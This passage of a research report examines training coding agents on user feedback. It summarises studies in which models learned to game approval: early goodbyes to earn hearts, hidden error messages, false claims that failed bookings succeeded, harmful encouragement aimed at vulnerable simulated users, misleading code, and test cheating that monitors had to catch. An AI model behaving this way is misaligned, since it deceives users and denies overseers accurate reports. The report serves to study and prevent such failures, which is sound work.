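| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained most heavily on hearts began repeatedly saying goodbye to people who were still typing. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

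The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to earn real users' approval, but weaker evidence that it served them better. The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues found that the models' main change was a more cheerful tone.

Hearts had seemed a sensible choice because, in earlier data, a user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But this kind of correlation can stop holding once a model is trained to earn hearts. Someone who gives a heart after a useful conversation may come back because the conversation was useful, but a model can also earn a heart with a well-timed goodbye when the conversation wasn't useful.

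The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering the data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward. The team suggests controlling the goodbyes by rewarding hearts only when a response also scores high on helpfulness. A coding company could similarly count a thumbs-up only if the code passes tests that the agent didn't write.

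### When users can't see the failure

Meta's researchers could spot the goodbyes by reading conversations, but an agent's user often sees much less than the agent does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people judge work they see only in part. In one of its examples, an assistant installs software and can send error messages where the user won't see them.

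Suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1. A user who sees an error message values the result at −1. A user who sees no message might think there is a 70% chance the installation worked and would value it at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Hiding the error therefore raises the apparent value by 1.4, while the true value stays at −1. Training on the user's judgements teaches the assistant to hide errors.

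Lang and colleagues consider cases where each situation always looks the same to the person judging it. They prove that if training on apparent value leads to a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must make its work look better than it is, sacrifice some real value to make a good impression, or both. Filling a log with needless detail is an example of the second. The proof assumes unlimited feedback, so collecting more clicks wouldn't solve the problem.

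The gap would disappear if the user knew exactly how the assistant tended to behave and reasoned perfectly from that. Someone who knew that the assistant hid every error would find a log with no errors much less reassuring. Real users can learn some of this from experience, but a new version of the model may behave differently.

### Lying about a failed booking

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), an early controlled study, showed a model learning this kind of concealment. The model talked to simulated users, whose ratings marked some conversations as especially good or bad. The researchers then trained the model on those labels using KTO, the training method that needs only a good or bad label, and repeated the process with each new version.

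In one task, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it mentioned the error. The model started out well behaved but learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as if it had never tried to book.

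The researchers also tested whether a model would learn to treat some users differently. In simulated therapy conversations, certain users gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged them to do something harmful, such as using drugs. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving nearly everyone else suitable advice.

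A company could easily miss this in its average approval rate. If harmful encouragement raised approval from 30% to 80% among 2% of users and changed nothing for the rest, overall approval would rise by one percentage point. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, since the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour, with mixed results. They added ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice, but it improved scores on the public tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, and in the booking task it stopped the model from learning to lie, but the model instead learned to talk users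 out of booking, which is harder to detect.

A language model played the users in these experiments, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. Real travellers might be more suspicious, and many would discover the missing ticket before they rated anything. The main model, Llama 3 8B, was small. Similar problems appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those are also much weaker than the coding agents of 2026. A stronger model might resist such training better, or find more convincing ways to mislead people. The experiments show that the training method can produce deception, but a company can't use them to determine how often it would happen in its own product.

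A coding agent that reports passing tests is in much the same position as the booking assistant. If the shop's agent had been unable to start the test database, an honest report would have given the developer another problem to solve, while "all tests pass" would probably have received the same thumbs-up as before. The agent could also have suggested that the change was too small to need testing, much as the booking model talked people out of their trips.

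Coding does offer better ways to catch the lie. The developer can often scroll up and read the commands. The company can also check automatically that the tests ran and passed before it counts the thumbs-up. Bad advice to skip the tests is harder to check for automatically, because skipping them is sometimes reasonable.

### Programs that pass the obvious tests

Even a truthful report of passing tests can mislead if the tests are too easy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a pilot, they found that people checking a program typically wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers didn't have enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated the evaluators by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34.

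This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). It also approximates reasonably well the feedback of the shop's developer, who might have tried one ordinary order before clicking yes.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on this reward. Ten students who knew Python then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

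Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while the share of correct programs hardly changed. On problems where both versions of the model failed, the students approved 29.6% of the original model's programs and 47.9% of the trained model's. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase. The trained model's faulty programs could pass every test a student wrote, whereas the original model's typically failed the first. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so the students relied more on their tests.

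*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the experiment's code. Most of the paper concerns a separate task, in which a model answered questions about a story. The software had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model lacked the information it needed to answer, and the reward model wasn't given the story at all. Training could therefore teach the model to sound convincing but could hardly teach it to answer correctly.

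They repeated one version of that task with complete stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment found no improvement. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result for that task therefore seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

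The programming experiment had a milder form of the same fault. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the study with people, so they haven't refuted the programming result. Wen and colleagues report that models rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests the choice of reward mattered. The direction of the programming result seems more trustworthy than its size.

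The criticism concerns training on paid evaluators' verdicts. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Carroll worked on both this critique and the booking study.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Drawing on their work on Cursor's agent, Composer, Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder in real use than in simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but users trying to get work done are "less forgiving", so each attempt to exploit the reward in effect gives the developers a bug report.

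The release of GPT-4o partly supports them. OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full rollout, although users in its earlier, smaller test had seemed pleased. Meta's experiment is evidence against them, since users gave the model more hearts as it said goodbye more often. Cursor found Composer's needless questions through monitoring, and doesn't report that complaints played any part.

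The share of false claims users must catch to keep lying from earning more than honesty depends on how the company treats honest failure. Suppose the agent can either admit a failed fix or falsely claim success, and a yes earns 1 and a no −1. If users approve 30% of honest admissions, an admission earns −0.4 on average. If they catch a share c of the false claims before answering, a false claim earns 1 − 2c on average. Lying therefore earns more than honesty unless users catch at least 70% of the false claims.

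Because users rarely discover lies, the company could penalize each exposed lie more heavily. With a penalty of 5, users would need to catch only about 23% of lies. But the company would have to know which "no" responses referred to lies. It could learn this from a reply such as "you said the tests passed, but they never ran", but not from a thumbs-down alone.

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team makes a related argument, that users' judgements are "relatively robust" because they rest on whether the work was useful. This is persuasive for faults that users run into, such as crashes, because flattery can't hide them. It is less persuasive for a program that works but is insecure, or for the shop's order total before anyone has tried two addresses.

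Qwen's successful training on engineers' replies is inconclusive because the model learned from stored conversations. It couldn't try new behaviour on the engineers, see what they approved and train again. The simulated booking assistant learned to lie by repeating those steps, and Cursor's five-hour cycle repeats them too. To test the claim, a company would have to train a model on users' reactions over many updates and have experts check at each stage whether approved work was still correct.

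Replacing users with automatic tests wouldn't avoid the problem. The Qwen team's agent solved 28.6% of benchmark tasks by cheating before the team added a quality check and monitoring to its test-based training, and 0.6% afterwards. Gui (2026) later found in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every leading coding model in the study tried to find the answers to hard problems instead of working them out.

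### Letting people see the consequences

If users are harder to fool once they have seen the result, feedback given at that point should produce a more honest model. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. The customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see which products have it.

The researchers trained one model on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer had made a choice and seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television met the requirement. A language model supplied the ratings for both. Then 200 people used the two assistants.

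| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A value of −1 means the person bought something without the required feature, 0 means they bought nothing, and 1 means they bought the cheapest suitable product. The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. In a separate example, a model trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while a model trained on later ratings correctly said that none did.

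Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator isn't given what the assistant told the customer. The assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by raising the customer's hopes, so it has no reason to exaggerate, even if the simulator is inaccurate.

For code, a company can often produce a real outcome by running the program. Next to the thumbs buttons, it could show the shop's developer the totals for several test orders, including one shipped to two addresses. The developer could then see the missing charge before answering. But shopping for a product with one required feature is far simpler than judging a large program, and a demonstration helps only if someone thinks of the right cases to test.

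A separate program would also have to run the demonstration, choosing the test orders, running them and showing the totals without letting the shop's agent change any of it. If the agent chose the orders, training could teach it to leave out the one with two addresses, which is the kind of tampering that MONA is meant to prevent.

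## What can the answers do besides serve as a reward?

Besides using the answers as rewards, a company can use them to compare versions of an agent, find the agent's failures or correct its instructions. The answers can also combine a person's judgement with an automatic test, as they would if the shop's developer saw the totals for several test orders before answering. Companies train coding agents mostly on tests alone, so the value of users' answers depends partly on what they add to the tests.

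### Users and tests as judges

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team proposes three criteria for a training signal. Scalability is whether a company can produce the signal cheaply in the amounts training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intention the signal reflects. Robustness is whether the signal stays accurate on unusual inputs and when a model is training to score well on it.

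Qwen thinks most signals meet only two of the criteria. It rates tests as scalable and fairly robust, but says they cover "only a thin layer of intent". Expert review is faithful and robust but too expensive to scale. Qwen calls users the most faithful judges, since the intention is theirs. That is more convincing for the typed complaints Qwen trained on than for clicks. Taking the evidence on clicks into account, the comparison looks like this:

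| Criterion | Automated tests | Users' quick verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | Cheap to run any number of times, once somebody has written them | Cheap to collect, but only for work a user has seen, and most users don't answer |
| Faithfulness | Cover only the behaviour their authors thought of | Reflect what the user wanted, as far as the user can see the result |
| Robustness | Usually give the same result every time, but a model can learn to cheat | Vary between people, and a model can learn to please or mislead them |

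Many code changes come without tests. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) looked at pull requests from popular Python projects and found that only 28% of those meeting its other requirements came with tests.

Some automatic checks don't need anyone to write a test. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) proposes rewarding each step for reducing the errors that programming tools already report. With the paper's example weights, removing three errors earns an edit 1.5. This reward arrives immediately and applies to one step, which makes credit assignment much easier. But it wouldn't have helped with the shop's order total, because `shipping[0]` is valid code and produces no error.

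### What happened when Qwen trained on tests

Qwen built its training tasks from real pull requests. It restored each project to its state before the fix and kept a test only if it failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code. An agent earned the reward if its code passed these tests.

A test that meets this standard can still be wrong for the task. Qwen therefore had an AI agent inspect each task and remove those whose instructions were unclear or didn't match the tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two SWE-bench tests and made little difference on a third. Faulty tasks were especially common among those the agent never solved, so a company could easily mistake a broken task for a hard one.

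Filtering doesn't stop an agent from cheating on a sound task. In about 4% of attempts, Qwen's agent retrieved an existing solution, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. Qwen added a monitor that examines the agent's commands, internet use and edits, and penalises suspicious behaviour. An AI reviewer regularly looks for new tricks, and Qwen adds the recurring ones to the list of behaviours the monitor checks for.

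| Average over three SWE-bench tests | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Solved honestly | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| "Solved" by cheating | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by nearly eight percentage points, so a company that looked only at test results would have chosen the model that cheated.

Qwen credits these results to filtering and monitoring together, but the table compares training with and without the monitor. Qwen also used its monitor to count the cheating, so any trick the monitor missed was counted as an honest solution, and the true improvement could be smaller.

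### What tests miss and what people miss

People often reject code that passes its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 AI-written changes from three projects. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests, but METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't respond to criticism.

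People who review proposed changes to the Linux operating system also focus on issues that tests rarely cover. According to *Learning From Developers* (2026), 92.7% of the feedback on these changes came from people and the rest from automatic tools. Comments on design alone made up 40% of all feedback.

An agent's users notice its behaviour as well as its code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes, misunderstood the request in 27%, misreported its own work in 23% and written faulty code in only 18% (an episode could fall into several categories). Tests of the finished code would miss many of these problems. For example, an agent that keeps asking for confirmation after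 the developer has told it to stop asking may still write correct code.

Faulty code became a smaller share of these episodes over time, while violated instructions and false reports became a larger one. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour correct code over following instructions and reporting honestly. Their method can't detect problems that developers fixed without complaining, which probably include many small coding errors.

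Tests are better than yes/no answers at catching faults that are easy to check for but hard to notice. The shop's developer approved an edit whose fault would have shown up in a single order with two addresses. Tests are also more consistent than people. When METR asked maintainers to review human-written changes that their projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%, and METR had to adjust its estimate for this. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), each of the 90 AI-written patches got the same test results in three separate runs.

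Tests can give the same result every time and still be wrong. When the researchers checked those 90 patches by hand, they found that the test results were wrong for 11. Eight patches that had failed were correct, mostly because a test required a detail that the instructions never mentioned, such as the exact text of a message. Three patches that had passed were incorrect because they failed on inputs the tests didn't cover. The researchers had deliberately chosen many borderline patches, so tests would normally be wrong less often.

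OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports similar faults in SWE-Bench Pro, with some tests too strict and others too lenient, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looked for tests that were too strict. When the researchers loosened the suspicious requirement and reran failed solutions, 64% to 72% passed. Loosening a requirement on tasks that hadn't looked suspicious still let 32% pass, so part of the effect comes from making any test easier.

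METR found much less of this problem. Its maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected an acceptable fix. The sample was small, and people had already screened the benchmark for unfair tests.

Tests and users make different mistakes, so a company could learn a lot by inspecting sessions where they disagree. If the tests pass but the user answers "bad", the tests may be too lenient or the agent may have ignored an instruction. A "good" answer after failed tests may mean that the tests are too strict or that the user missed a fault. No study here tested this way of choosing sessions, but it would need only a small fraction of the answers that training does.

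### Comparing two versions

To choose between two versions by their shares of positive answers, a company needs this many answers for each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two satisfaction rates. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). For a rise from 80% to 82%,

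n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1476) / 0.02² ≈ 6,000

If users rate one session in 100, the company needs about 600,000 sessions per version. Detecting a rise from 80% to 81% takes about 24,600 answers per version, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

The formula treats every answer as independent, but one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. If each user gives five ratings with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the company needs 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many ratings, or about 13,000.

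GitHub (2026) ran a comparison on this scale to test a memory system that lets Copilot's agents save facts about a project for later sessions. Positive feedback on Copilot's code-review comments rose from 75% to 77%, and the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was below 0.00001. GitHub doesn't publish the number of ratings, but a result that strong would take roughly 18,000 per version, assuming equal groups and independent ratings. In a separate test of Copilot's coding agent, developers merged 90% of its pull requests with memory and 83% without it.

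According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the company also checks thumbs ratings against whether developers fix the problems Copilot points out before they merge the code. Positive feedback rose by 6% with one model, so GitHub chose it even though it took 16% longer to review code.

Using the ratings to choose between two versions of a model optimizes for them less strongly than training on them does, because the model doesn't adjust to each answer. But a company that does this hundreds of times is still selecting for whatever users approve of. The comparison is also a poor safeguard if the company has already trained the model on the same kind of rating, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o showed.

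### Turning failures into test tasks

A company can use "bad" ratings to choose which sessions to read. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 sessions leave users dissatisfied, and 50 of those users answer "bad". Reading 50 sessions at random would turn up about five failures, while reading the 50 rated "bad" could turn up 50. Uneven response rates do less harm here because the company needs examples of failure, not an estimate of how common it is. The company will still miss faults that users never notice.

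The company can then turn a failure into a test task for future versions. For the shop, an engineer would restore the code from before the agent's edit and write two tests. The first would go back during checkout and check for a duplicate shipping charge. It should fail on the old code and pass on a correct fix. The second would place an order to two addresses. It should pass on the old code and on a correct fix, but fail on the agent's edit.

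*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which repaired SWE-Bench Pro, used a good check for unfair tasks. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote code from the revised instructions, and the revision was kept only if this code passed the hidden tests. The paper set aside 73 tasks whose faults lay in the tests or the surrounding software.

Tang and colleagues propose running their analysis continuously on live sessions to find cases for benchmarks. They couldn't determine the cause of about 27% of the problems from the conversations, and suggest also saving snapshots of the project, which means collecting more of the user's code, with permission. Permission may also depend on how the data will be used. Anthropic promises not to train on the transcripts users share after its survey, so it couldn't use one as a training task, though the promise may not rule out using one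 only to test a model.

### Changing the instructions instead of the model

Training changes a model for everyone who uses it. A team can instead change the instructions its own agent reads at the start of each session. For the shop, the single line "Keep one shipping charge for each address" would be enough.

Warp, which makes a terminal with built-in agents, does this routinely. Segner (2026), in *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude*, explains that Warp keeps an agent's instructions in a file called a skill. People comment on the agent's work, and a second agent regularly collects their comments and proposes a small edit to the file, which a person approves or rejects. In one case, an agent that sorts bug reports and requests had left off the label "ready to spec". A Warp employee explained why the label belonged there, and the second agent proposed a clearer rule for using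 it.

According to Segner, Warp values detailed comments from experts more than thumbs ratings. But approving or rejecting the proposed edit is also a yes/no answer, and the person giving it can read everything they are judging. The article is on the website for Claude, the model Warp uses, and gives no controlled measurement of the improvement.

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a similar method at Microsoft. When a developer accepted a reviewer's comment about a mistake that could recur, the team added a rule to the agent's instructions. The list grew from 5 rules to 18 in four weeks. The team tracked nine kinds of mistake over 11 sessions and found no repeats in 74 "exposures".

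That result is weaker than it sounds because the 74 exposures count every session after a rule's introduction, whether or not the agent had a chance to repeat the mistake. The study also covered only one organisation and had no comparison group. The team found that one rule required the agent to close every resource of a certain type while another required it to leave some of them open. They resolved the conflict by narrowing the first rule.

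Agents don't reliably follow written rules, either. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected corrections from one developer's sessions and tested whether six models followed them in 19 later tasks. The tasks contained 29 opportunities to follow a preference, such as cleaning up temporary files.

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory tool | 42.5% |
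| Relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with checks | 70.1% |

To make a check, TellOnce works out what a correction requires and where it applies, then writes a small program or a set of questions for an AI judge. It tests the check on invented examples before using it. If the agent later breaks the rule, TellOnce can block the action or ask for a revision. Rules it can't reliably check remain as text.

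Zhou and colleagues then ran larger tests with simulated users. On one benchmark, TellOnce reduced the share of responses that broke a preference by 19 to 42 percentage points compared with the best competing memory system. The agents completed their tasks about as well as before. In a separate coding experiment, agents learned from feedback on 60 tasks, then attempted 49 new ones. One model's final score rose from 62.8 to 68.2, but another's only from 57.6 to 58.2. Remembering corrections seems to help agents respect preferences more than it helps them write correct code.

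Rules are also easier to undo than training. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) reports that a project's owners can read and delete the memories Copilot has stored about it. A mistaken rule about shipping would affect one shop until somebody removed it, while a mistaken reward could affect other people's code, and nobody could find it by reading the model's weights. But the shop's rule does nothing for other projects with the same problem, so a company that wants a better model for everyone still has to train one.

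### A prompt designed for training

A more useful question for the shop's developer might be: "The agent changed how the order total counts shipping. Does the total come out right on the orders you've tried?" The developer could answer "yes", "no" or "I haven't tried it".

The question is about a single edit, so the company knows which output the answer applies to. GitHub's thumbs ratings on individual review comments have the same advantage, and Qwen improved its agent by judging responses separately. This suggests that clicks on single edits would train an agent better than session ratings, but no study here compared the two.

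The question states a horizon by asking about results, so developers shouldn't answer yes just because the edit looks sensible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that wording changed people's judgements in some settings but not others. No one has tested whether it would work on busy developers.

The company should choose which edits to ask about at random, and follow up with people who don't answer. Morandi and Viswanathan's simulations show that voluntary ratings can badly misstate satisfaction. The simulations didn't include training a model, so the benefit to training is also an inference.

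With the user's consent, the company can store the trajectory along with the answer, since training also requires the output and its context. The company should ask for this permission separately from the yes/no question, so that a refusal to share code doesn't count as a complaint about the code.

A week after a developer answers, the company could check whether the edit is still in the code and ask again. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant served people much better when it was trained on ratings given after the outcome. Tang and colleagues cite a finding that only 44% of the code agents write survives into the versions developers save. Developers also delete good code when their plans change, so the company should treat a deletion as a reason to look more closely. None of the experiments in this report trained a coding agent on verdicts revised in this way.

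The company should run tests that the agent can't see and keep their results out of the reward. This requirement has the strongest evidence. Qwen's model that cheated passed more tests than the one that didn't cheat, and in Google DeepMind's MONA experiment, an agent that wrote its own tests learned to make them easy.

The value of the whole design has so far only been inferred. A company could test it by training one model on these answers and another on the same number of ordinary thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, then comparing the two models on the hidden tests.
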